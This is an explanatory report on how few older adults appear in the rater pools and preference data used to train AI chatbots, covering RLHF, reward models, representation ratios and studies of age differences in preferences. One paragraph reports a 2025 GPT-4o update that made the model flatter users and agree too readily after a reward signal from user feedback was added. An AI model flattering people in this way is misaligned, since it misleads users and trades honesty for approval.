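# Older adults' underrepresentation in rater pools and preference data for AI training

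## How human ratings train an AI model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train them on enormous collections of writing and then adjust them, partly by asking people which of two answers is better. These people are called raters (many papers call them annotators, labellers or crowdworkers). All the raters for one dataset are its rater pool, and their recorded choices are preference data.

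Raters have mostly been young adults. Older adults (people aged 65 or over, unless a study uses a different cutoff) increasingly use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 23% of Americans that age used them, up from 12% two years earlier on a slightly different question. Whether their preferences reach the models depends on how the training works.

### From one choice to a tuned model

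Suppose someone types, "My knee hurts on the stairs. What should I do?" The model writes two answers. Answer A is five short bullet points. Answer B is longer, explains what might be wrong and asks about other health problems. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form one item of preference data.

The standard way to train a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves time because four ranked answers yield six pairs to compare, and nine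 yield 36.

The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score answers no person has read. In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point, because the scores are only reliable for text similar to what the raters saw.

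Ratings from a few dozen people had a large effect on InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But these raters were the people who had rated answers for training, plus a second group from the same vendors, so the result doesn't show whether people outside those workforces would agree.

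### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(score of A) turns this into 1 / [1 + exp(−gap)], where the gap is A's score minus B's. If the reward model gives the brisk list 1.35 and the longer answer 0.50, the gap is 0.85. Since exp(−0.85) is about 0.43 and 1/1.43 is about 0.70, the predicted chance that a rater picks the list is 70%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the gap, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

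Fitting works in the opposite direction, adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the average of −log P(chosen over rejected). At a gap of 0.85, each rater who picks the list adds 0.36 to the total and each rater who picks the longer answer adds 1.21. If 70 raters in 100 pick the list, the total is smallest when the gap is almost exactly 0.85. The gap therefore reflects how opinion in the pool divides, but not which raters chose which answer, because the formula has one score per answer and no term for the rater.

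Many preference datasets assume this model, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. Its basic form also does not allow ties. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used an extended version that does, but they used it to compare finished chatbots, not to train one. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often keep only a win or a loss for training, even when raters have marked how strongly they feel.

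### Tuning directly on the choices

A developer can also do without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with what the reinforcement-learning step tries to maximise:

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here β sets the price of drifting. Mathematicians already knew the best solution to this kind of problem. The tuned model should give each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

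score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Two answers to the same prompt share the last term, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The prediction of the rater's choice then depends only on the language model before and after tuning, so developers can fit the model directly to those choices.

For the knee question, each training step makes the list more likely and the longer answer less likely, and the effect is stronger when the model currently ranks the longer answer higher. With β at 0.5, the model matches a 70% preference once its odds of writing the list rather than the longer answer have grown about 5.5-fold. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found the method at least as effective as the older one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes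 it as simpler to implement and more stable.

Direct tuning does little to help a group that is missing from the data, because it uses the same choices by the same people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper on the purpose of raters, Coyne (2026) thinks almost all of his analysis also applies to direct tuning.

### Where the judgements come from

Paid raters supply much of the human data. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and that developers typically buy the data from vendors. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000.

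User feedback comes from ordinary users of a product, who press thumbs up or down or choose between two answers. Some companies may train on these signals, and others only use them to compare models. The remaining source is AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of a person, following a developer's written criteria. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

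Older people can be missing from any of these sources of ratings. A vendor's workforce consists of whoever takes that kind of work. User feedback comes only from people who use the model, and Pew Research Center found that 7% of Americans aged 65 or over use a chatbot daily, compared with 31% of those under 30. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that AI feedback moves decisions to the judging model and whoever prompts it. That model has usually learned from somebody's preferences too, so it could carry over an existing skew, though the extent would have to be measured.

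Coyne lists four choices that a pipeline's designers also make about raters: whom to select, what to instruct them to do, how to check their work and how to combine their judgements. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors with a screening test that partly measured agreement with the researchers' own labels. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they had only one person judge most comparisons. They acknowledged that the model follows the preferences of the raters, of the researchers who instructed them, and of the customers who supplied the prompts.

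On Coyne's account, whether the age of raters matters depends on their role. If their role is to extend the designer's own judgement to cases the designer has no time for, older and younger raters should give the same answers, and disagreement is noise. If their role is to provide evidence, factual questions call for expertise, while questions about what the public prefers call for a pool that resembles the public. The pool must also resemble the public if raters act as a kind of representative body with some authority over the system. Many designers check quality by measuring how often raters agree with each other, but this check is poorly suited to learning what different groups want. An older rater who consistently sees things differently can get an agreement score similar to that of a careless rater.

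### Who counts as older

Researchers do not agree on the age at which someone counts as an older adult. AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, surveys people aged 50 and over, as in *Navigating the World of AI* (2026). Petrova and colleagues use 55 and over as their top age band. In *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning*, Chu, Donato-Woodger and colleagues (2024) found datasets whose "older" group began at 50, but for their own review they used 60 and over or, failing that, the oldest band available. In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) studied collections of face photographs and split older adults into 65–74, 75–84 and 85 and over.

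A single wide age band can hide large differences in how much older adults use AI. Pew Research Center found that 42% of Americans aged 50 to 64 use chatbots, nearly double the share among those 65 and over. Daily use was 19% in the younger group and 7% in the older one. A 55+ band includes people from both groups, and a study can fill it without recruiting anyone over 65. AARP found a similar but smaller difference within its 50+ sample, where people in their fifties more often called themselves intermediate or advanced users and people over 70 more often had never used AI.

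Moving the cutoff to 65 doesn't solve the problem, because a 66-year-old who still works is then in the same category as a 90-year-old in a care home. *New Horizons in artificial intelligence in the healthcare of older people*, a medical review, cites a United Nations warning that most datasets treat older people as one cohort. Chu and colleagues call the resulting error aggregation bias, in which a conclusion about a large group overrides what is distinctive about a smaller group within it. Age may not be the best way to group older people. For the interviews in *AI and Independence Among Older Adults* (2026), AARP sorted people by whether they were at an active, supported or assisted stage of ageing.

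Narrower age bands cost more because each needs enough raters for a stable estimate. Recording year of birth costs almost nothing and lets analysts choose the bands afterwards, but it is rare, at least for face data. Park and colleagues found that only a fifth of the face data collections whose documentation covered age gave actual ages or birth dates.

### Three ways of being missing

A model may not learn what older adults prefer if they are absent from the rater pool, if other raters outvote them, or if nobody asks them about the things they care about.

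In the simplest case, a rater pool includes no older adults. Many preference judgements come from a very small pool, sometimes the developer's own staff, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. A small pool can still include older people if it is drawn at random. If 15% of a population is 65 or over, roughly the American figure that Park and colleagues cite, a random sample of forty people would include six of them on average, and the chance of including none is below 0.2%. But developers recruit from platforms, vendors and offices, so the age of the pool depends on who is already there.

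Older adults can be outvoted even in a pool that includes them in fair numbers. If ten raters in a hundred are over 65 and mostly want the longer answer about the knee, while the other ninety mostly want the list, the list scores higher when each answer gets a single score. The tuned model then tends to give lists to a user of 80 as much as to a user of 25. If each comparison has only one rater, the disagreement may never be noticed. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

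Preference data can miss what some people want because raters judge only the prompts and answers they are shown. The InstructGPT prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and probably did not cover retired people's questions well. A rater's choice also shows only that one answer was better than the alternatives offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, raters who wanted a religious one have to pick between two secular ones, and their choices don't show that preference.

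Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in five countries choose among answers written to reflect different values, then collected answers to the same everyday prompts from 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. An AI judge classified the answers and was 80–91% accurate on those whose leaning the researchers knew. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the gap is too wide for the judge's errors to account for it.

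Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. Adding more raters, of any age, would not have increased these shares. Zhang and colleagues chose these values because people around the world disagree about them, not because older and younger people do. A designer who wanted older adults' preferences would still have to find out which differences to show them.

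## Counting older adults among the raters

The simplest measure of whether a rater pool includes enough older people is the representation ratio, which is older adults' share of the raters divided by their share of the people the model should serve. At a ratio of 1, the two shares are equal. At 0.5, older adults' share of the raters is half their share of the people the model should serve, and at 0 the pool has no older adults.

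The result depends heavily on the population chosen for comparison. Raters are adults, so it makes sense to leave children out. Census Bureau estimates for 2024 imply that about 23% of American adults are 65 or over, compared with 18% of Americans of all ages. A developer might prefer to compare its raters with people who use chatbots every day, about 7% of whom are 65 or over. A pool with 7% of its raters in that age group would score 1 against daily users but 0.3 against all adults.

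Some older people may stay away from chatbots because the answers don't suit them. Matching the rater pool to current users would keep those people out of the data that could change the answers. The ratios below use all adults as the comparison group unless otherwise noted.

### Finding the ages

Researchers who report their raters' ages usually collect them through a voluntary survey and put the results in an appendix. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wrote that when people might disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include people from the groups it will affect. They surveyed their own raters anonymously and promised that the answers would not affect anyone's job.

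Other researchers don't ask raters their ages. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), for example, used raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and instead gives statistics for the whole platform from 2018. Those statistics describe the platform's workers several years earlier, so they don't show how old the paper's raters were.

Even when researchers ask raters their age, the age bands can be too wide to identify older adults. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built DICES, a collection of safety ratings, to study how different kinds of raters disagree. They recorded age by generation and grouped Generation X with all older generations. Generation X covers people born from the mid-1960s to about 1980, so someone in their mid-forties gets the same label as someone who is 85.

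Research on face photographs had the same problem earlier. In 2021, Park and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 92 collections of faces and found only five that recorded anyone over 65, and one that recorded anyone over 85. Only 24 of the 92 had any information about age, so some of the rest may well contain older faces that nobody documented. An auditor could guess ages from those photographs but not from a preference record, so a rater's age is probably lost if the developer didn't ask for it at the time.

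### The published tables

Most of the age tables from AI companies date from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the InstructGPT contractors, and 19 of about 40 replied. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, one was between 55 and 64, and none was older.

In 2022, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published two papers that used paid crowdworkers. Bai, Jones and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had people try to provoke harmful replies. Both papers report identical age figures for 115 workers, so the figures almost certainly come from one survey and should be counted once. Bai and colleagues also reported on 28 "select" workers, whom they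 had picked for the quality of their conversations.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google described the raters who judged the safety of answers from LaMDA, an early chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described the British raters for Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind. Volunteers wrote and ranked the answers in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), a free public dataset.

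Three later studies come from research on whose values a model should follow. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) collected the views of a sample chosen to resemble American adults. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) had 1,095 participants, and *Label from Somewhere* (2026) had 30 annotators.

| Pool | Year | Survey answers | 55 or over | 65 or over |
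|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors (Ouyang and colleagues) | 2022 | 19 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Anthropic general workers (Bai and colleagues; Ganguli and colleagues) | 2022 | 115 | 15.7% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic select workers (Bai and colleagues) | 2022 | 28 | 0% | 0% |
| LaMDA safety raters (Thoppilan and colleagues) | 2022 | 116 | 15% | 4% |
| Sparrow raters, UK (Glaese and colleagues) | 2022 | – | 12% | 3% |
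| OpenAssistant volunteers (Köpf and colleagues) | 2023 | 270 | median age 26 | – |
| *Chain of Alignment* | 2024 | – | 35% | top band is 55+ |
| *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* | 2025 | 1,095 | between 4% and 13% | at most 4% |
| *Label from Somewhere* | 2026 | 30 | mean age 34 | oldest was 67 |

The LaMDA figures have no unit, but the column adds up to 99, so they are probably percentages. In the 2025 study, 8.6% of participants were 51 to 60 and 4.2% were over 60, so the share over 55 can only be given as a range.

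Anthropic's general workers had a representation ratio of 1.7/23, or about 0.07, for people aged 65 and over. Two of the 115 workers were that old, whereas a proportional group would have included 26. The ratio for LaMDA's raters was about 0.17. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among these raters, and thought this was to be expected given how they had recruited them. Britain's adults are about as old as America's, so the ratio for Sparrow's raters is roughly 0.13.

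The shortfall looks much smaller at a cutoff of 55. According to the census figures in *Chain of Alignment*, 37% of American adults are 55 or over, which gives Anthropic's general workers a ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.07. Nearly all of the workers in that group were between 55 and 64. A developer that reported only the share aged 55 or over could truthfully describe this pool as somewhat short of older people, even though it had almost nobody of retirement age.

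### How far to trust a small survey

These surveys were small, and many raters didn't answer them. If two of the 40 or so InstructGPT contractors had been over 65, a survey answered by a random 19 contractors would have missed both about 27% of the time. The survey is good evidence that the pool was young, but weaker evidence that it had nobody over 65.

Nonresponse is a bigger worry for the Anthropic figures, since only 115 of the 324 people in the red-teaming study answered. Older workers might have been less willing to fill in the form. But for the full group to match the American adult population, about 73 of the 209 people who didn't answer (35%) would have had to be 65 or over, compared with 1.7% of those who did. Nonresponse could easily move the estimate by a few points, but it seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

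Köpf and colleagues announced the OpenAssistant survey on the project's Discord channel, an online chat group, and warned that it would mostly reach people who were active there at the time. Respondents were 89% male, with a median age of 26. Contributors who hadn't joined the chat could have been older, though a volunteer project that grew out of the open-source programming community was unlikely to attract many retirees.

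A table can also count the same person more than once. Google asked volunteers to hold conversations with LaMDA, and some came to several sessions. Thoppilan and colleagues had removed names to protect privacy, so they could not tell when someone had filled in the survey again. A 70-year-old who filled it in at three sessions would be counted as three older adults.

### Counting comparisons as well as people

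A reward model learns from comparisons, so a rater who makes a thousand of them has far more influence than one who makes ten. Crowdworkers often contribute very unequal amounts. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 of some 300 workers made about 80% of the attacks on the model. Köpf and colleagues found that a small number of very active users had contributed much of the OpenAssistant data, on a website that awarded points for completed tasks and ranked contributors on leaderboards.

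Suppose a pool has 115 raters, two of them over 65. Twenty raters make 80% of the comparisons in equal shares, and the other 95 split the remaining 20% equally. If both older raters are among the 95, they make 0.4% of the comparisons. If one is among the busy 20, they make 4.2%, and if both are, they make 8%. They are 1.7% of the raters in all three cases.

An audit should therefore calculate the ratio a second time, with comparisons in place of people:

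(comparisons judged by older raters / all comparisons) / (older adults / all adults)

Older adults probably made a smaller share of Anthropic's comparisons than their share of the workers suggests. Bai and colleagues chose a group of select workers from their most prolific workers, mainly for how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and kept them on throughout the project. None of the 28 select workers in the survey was 55 or over. If the select group had supplied 80% of the comparisons and the general workers had split the rest evenly, people aged 55 or over would have made about 3% of the total, despite being 16% of the general workers.

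That 80% is an assumption, because nobody can work out how many comparisons older people made. Ganguli and colleagues said they could not connect demographic data with anyone's work because they had collected it anonymously. Ouyang and colleagues also kept their survey anonymous. Anonymity protects raters and probably gets more honest answers. Storing a broad age band next to a random rater number would make the count possible and, in a large pool, reveal little about anyone. In a pool with two people over 65, even the age band comes close to identifying them.

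### Where paid raters come from

Mechanical Turk's workforce was fairly young in 2018. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* repeats figures showing that 60% of the site's workers were born after 1980 and 80% after 1970, which leaves at most a fifth aged about 48 or over. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited most of their general workers from the same site a few years later, inviting only workers in the United States who held its "master" qualification. They got an older group, with 39% aged 45 or over and nobody under 25. The age bands and years don't match exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a platform's average age is a poor guide to the age of the people who do a particular job.

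Researchers can recruit people aged 55 and over through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research studies, by setting age targets. *Chain of Alignment* set targets for age, gender and political party, and 35% of its Prolific sample was 55 or over, close to the census figure of 37%. The 30 Prolific participants in *Label from Somewhere* were younger, with an average age of 34 and a range of 19 to 67. *Chain of Alignment*'s single 55+ band doesn't show how many participants were over 65 or 75.

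A sample that meets an age target can still be atypical in other ways. The *Chain of Alignment* participants were more optimistic about AI than the American public, slightly better educated and less often Hispanic. Older people who sign up for online studies may differ from others their age in similar ways, and perhaps by more, since signing up is less common at their age.

When data firms recruit raters for a developer, the age of the pool depends partly on where the raters live. OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI, one of these firms, and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Of those who answered the survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The Philippines and Bangladesh have much younger populations than the United States, so even a random sample of their adults would include too few older people to represent American users.

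Data firms now also hire doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to judge difficult answers. This could raise the average age, since expertise takes years to build and a retired doctor might welcome paid work at home. But a firm that requires a medical degree can also hire doctors in their thirties. Earlier figures give little reason to expect that higher standards bring in older people. Nearly 90% of the InstructGPT respondents had a university degree, and about three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's select workers, chosen for the quality of their conversations, were younger than its general workers. None of the 28 select workers was over 54, which would have had about a 1.5% chance of happening if the two groups had the same age mix.

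Neither case involved hiring people for long professional experience, so they don't settle the question. A data firm could answer it for its own workforce by publishing paid hours by age band, separately for specialists and everyone else.

The company tables also can't show who rates answers for the models of 2025 and 2026. They describe a few dozen or a hundred people who worked on systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced. The companies have also changed their suppliers and methods, so the current raters could be older or younger. OpenAI publishes regular age figures for 2025 and 2026, but these cover ChatGPT users, not the people it pays to judge answers.

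### Users as a second pool

Users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings go into training are a second pool of raters that nobody recruits. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 American adults in February 2026, and the results are enough to estimate this pool's age mix.

To find what share of daily users are 65 or over, multiply that group's share of the adult population by its rate of daily use (7%), then divide by the rate for all adults (24%):

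0.23 × 0.07 / 0.24 = 0.067

So older adults make up about 6.7% of daily users. Dividing that by their 23% share of the population gives a representation ratio of 0.29. The 23% appears in both steps and cancels, so the ratio is 7/24, and an error in the census figure would not affect it. By the same method, the ratio is 1.29 for adults under 30 and 1.42 for those aged 30 to 49.

The ratio gets lower as use gets heavier, and it varies a lot between products:

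| Who counts as a user | 65 or over | All adults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses any chatbot | 23% | 49% | 0.47 |
| Uses one daily | 7% | 24% | 0.29 |
| Uses one several times a day | 4% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Uses Meta AI | 10% | 14% | 0.71 |
| Uses Copilot | 10% | 17% | 0.59 |
| Uses Gemini | 11% | 24% | 0.46 |
| Uses ChatGPT | 19% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Uses Grok | 3% | 8% | 0.38 |
| Uses Claude | 1% | 6% | 0.17 |

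The percentages come from Pew Research Center, and the ratios come from dividing them. The lowest ratios are rough because Claude's 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5% before rounding. Still, if each company trained on its own users' feedback, Meta and Microsoft (which makes Copilot) would start with a noticeably older pool of users than Anthropic. One possible reason is that Meta AI and Copilot are built into apps and software that many older people already had, while people have to look for Claude.

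Older adults' rate of any chatbot use rose relative to the rate for all adults, from a ratio of 0.36 in 2024 (12% against 33%) to 0.47 in 2026, though a change in the survey question makes the exact rise uncertain. Over the same period, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups stayed at 43 percentage points because use among adults under 30 also rose, from 55% to 66%. The ratio is a better guide than the gap to the make-up of a feedback pool, and its rise suggests that the user base is gradually getting older.

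OpenAI's own data show a similar pattern. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that people under 26 had sent nearly half of the messages from adults who had stated their age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, but that those over 35 had gained ground. That could mean many more users aged 40 and no change among users aged 70. The document that launched OpenAI's usage statistics in February (OpenAI, 2026) has a chart with a separate line for people aged 65 or over, starting in July 2024. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) has since extended the series to September 2026.

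These figures count messages, which probably reflects how feedback accumulates better than counting users would, since someone who sends fifty messages a day has fifty chances to give feedback. They exclude people who opted out of having their conversations used for training, so they describe the conversations OpenAI could train on better than they describe ChatGPT use as a whole. But they include only people who told OpenAI their age, and older users may be more or less willing to do that than younger ones. They also leave out accounts that companies provide for their staff.

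Neither Pew Research Center's figures nor OpenAI's measure who gives feedback. If older users gave feedback half as often as others who used a chatbot just as much, their share of the feedback from American daily users would fall from 6.7% to about 3.5%. If they gave it twice as often, their share would rise to about 12.5%. A developer could check how often older users give feedback in its own records, at least for users who have given their age.

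In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Feedback from some users can therefore help change how a model talks to everyone, including people who never give any. OpenAI's account doesn't break the feedback down by age, so we can't tell from it how much came from people over 65, or whether they liked the flattery as much as younger users did.

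## Testing whether older raters judge differently

A young rater pool distorts a model only if older people would have chosen different answers. If 25-year-olds and 75-year-olds choose the same ones, recruiting more older raters will make the pool more representative of the public but change the trained model little.

Researchers have looked for age differences in two kinds of studies. In some, people compared or scored chatbots' answers, which is close to what raters do for AI training. In others, people labelled single texts as polite, offensive or unsafe. The labelling studies sometimes use narrower age bands, but they deserve less weight here because deciding whether an email is rude is a different task from choosing between two answers.

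### Chatbot rankings by age

The most direct evidence comes from HUMAINE, in which Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two unnamed chatbots at once, with the replies shown side by side. After at least three exchanges (the median was six), they said which chatbot was better overall or called it a tie. They did the same for four narrower qualities: core task performance; communication style; how smoothly the interaction went; and trust, ethics and safety. The task took about 15 minutes. Most conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject.

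Petrova and colleagues grouped participants by age (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over), ethnicity and political affiliation. Their statistical model gives each chatbot a general score, then adds or subtracts an amount for the rater's age band, ethnicity and politics. Estimating all three together helps separate their effects. Otherwise, a preference shared by conservatives could look like a preference of older people, because conservatives tend to be older.

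Age made the most difference to the rankings. A chatbot's rank within an age band differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older participants than younger ones, and came first among older participants in both countries.

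Older participants also called more ties. The tie rate for the overall judgement rose from 9.7% in the youngest age band to 12.5% in the oldest, and the rate for core task performance rose from 32% to 39%. For communication style, it was between 17% and 20% in every band.

### Why small differences can move ranks

Ranks can exaggerate differences between groups when several chatbots are almost equally good. HUMAINE scores a chatbot by its expected points against the other 27, with one point for a win and half for a tie. Suppose five chatbots lead the table with scores of 15.4, 15.3, 15.2, 15.1 and 15.0. If one age group likes the leader slightly less and its score falls to 14.9, it drops to fifth in that group's ranking, even though it lost only half a point over 27 contests, or about 0.02 points per contest.

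Chatbots were also this close together in parts of the real table. A group just below the top two, which included Magistral Medium, had closely overlapping ranges of uncertainty, and many lower down were statistically indistinguishable.

Each group's ranking was also based on a smaller sample than the headline number. Petrova and colleagues divided participants into 22 overlapping groups, such as Britons aged 55 or over, and each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Since every comparison involves two of the 28 chatbots, each chatbot appeared between 132 and 188 times per group on average. If a chatbot won about half of 160 comparisons, the margin of error on its win rate would be roughly eight percentage points. The statistical model reduces this uncertainty by using data from other groups, but a fall of four places could still reflect a very small change in preference.

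Random error probably doesn't explain the whole age effect, though. The ethnicity and politics groups were about as large as the age groups, so chance should have shifted their rankings too, but their ranks moved only about half as far. This comparison is imperfect because the statistical model shrinks differences more where groups look alike, so it may have removed more random error from the ethnicity and politics figures.

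Crowding alone also doesn't easily explain Magistral Medium's first place among young Americans. In the combined ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clear lead and a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A slight shift in taste would not have put Magistral Medium ahead of it. Younger and older participants most likely did differ in what they liked, but the ranks don't show by how much. Differences in win rates, with their margins of error, would measure this better.

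### Other explanations for the age difference

Even a real difference in the rankings might not come from age itself. Participants chose what to talk about, and people of 25 and 65 probably chose different topics. If one chatbot is better at medical questions and another at planning a night out, their rankings could vary by age even if people of all ages would agree about any particular answer. The statistical model has no term for topic. This may not matter to someone choosing a chatbot for older people, because it will have to answer the questions they ask, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to change the raters or the prompts.

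Experience with chatbots could have a similar effect. Pew Research Center found that older adults use them less. Newcomers may be impressed by things daily users take for granted. Petrova and colleagues didn't include experience, gender or education in their model. If experience explains the difference between older and younger raters, that difference could shrink as more older people become regular users.

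The model also assumes that age has the same effect on, for example, Labour and Conservative voters. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. The assumption held up well in the United States, where particular combinations of age and politics explained only 7% of the variation between groups. In Britain such combinations explained 35%, although some of the groups were small.

HUMAINE is weaker evidence about people over 65 than its size might suggest, because its top age band starts at 55 and people aged 55 to 64 could dominate it. About six in ten American adults aged 55 or over are at least 65, but the share may well be lower in an online panel. All the participants also came from Prolific and had to manage two streams of text at once. Petrova and colleagues' census weighting can correct older people's share of the results, but it can't make older people on Prolific typical of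 those who aren't.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to its participants and so benefits commercially from a finding that age matters. An independent analysis would therefore be useful, and it is possible because Petrova and colleagues have released their data.

### What a tie means

The rise in ties doesn't depend on the order of closely matched chatbots. The oldest and youngest bands each made at least 1,848 comparisons in each country, or at least 3,696 in total. If the comparisons were independent, a gap as large as 2.8 percentage points would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Some participants took part more than once, which weakens the calculation a little.

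The reason older participants called more ties is less clear. They did so when judging how well the chatbot had done the task, but tie rates for communication style hardly differed by age. A general reluctance to commit when unsure should have produced more ties on both. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older users found it harder to tell the chatbots apart on usefulness, perhaps because they had different ideas about what AI should do.

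A tie can also be a confident judgement that the differences between two answers don't matter. For example, one answer to the question about a knee that hurts on the stairs might add a table of exercises, which some raters would count as better performance. Someone who only wanted to know whether to see a doctor could call the answers equal because both told her. She could also call them equal because neither addressed what worried her. A developer would learn different things from these two ties, but HUMAINE records them the same way.

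How the chatbots were paired may also have contributed. An algorithm picked pairs separately for each group, choosing those whose outcomes it could least predict. If older participants got more evenly matched pairs, they would have had more reason to call ties.

People aged 55 or over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, so they still picked a winner in seven out of eight, and those preferences could be used in training. The trust, ethics and safety judgements were much less informative, with ties in 65% of all comparisons. Petrova and colleagues think a short chat on a topic of the user's choice rarely reveals these qualities.

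### What sets the favourites apart

Developers need to know why older participants preferred Gemini to Magistral before they can act on that preference. The rankings for narrower qualities suggest a possible reason. Among participants of all ages, Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly the interaction went, but seventh for core task performance and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at or near the top on every quality. Older people may therefore care less than younger people about how smoothly a conversation goes, and more about substance or reliability.

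The evidence for this is thin. It comes from two chatbots that also differ in many other ways, and the quality rankings combine all ages. In a pilot study with 514 people, Petrova and colleagues found that ratings of supposedly separate qualities rose and fell together, so someone who liked a chatbot tended to rate it highly on everything. Older participants also declared ties more often on task performance, which counts against the idea that they saw the biggest differences there.

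Measuring features of the answers is a better way to find out what people like. Two groups of researchers have done this with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models. In each conversation, participants saw two to four answers to their first message and scored each one on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each answer was to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect or toxicity (roughly, rudeness that might drive people away). They then tested whether these qualities predicted the scores, and whether the pattern differed between people under and over 45.

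Most people liked well-reasoned, nuanced answers and marked down those containing personal stories. The under-45s marked personal stories down more heavily than the over-45s did. For every ten-point rise in the estimated percentage chance that an answer contained one, their scores fell about 3% further, or about two points on a score of 70. The difference was larger for toxicity, at about 8%, or about six points on the same score.

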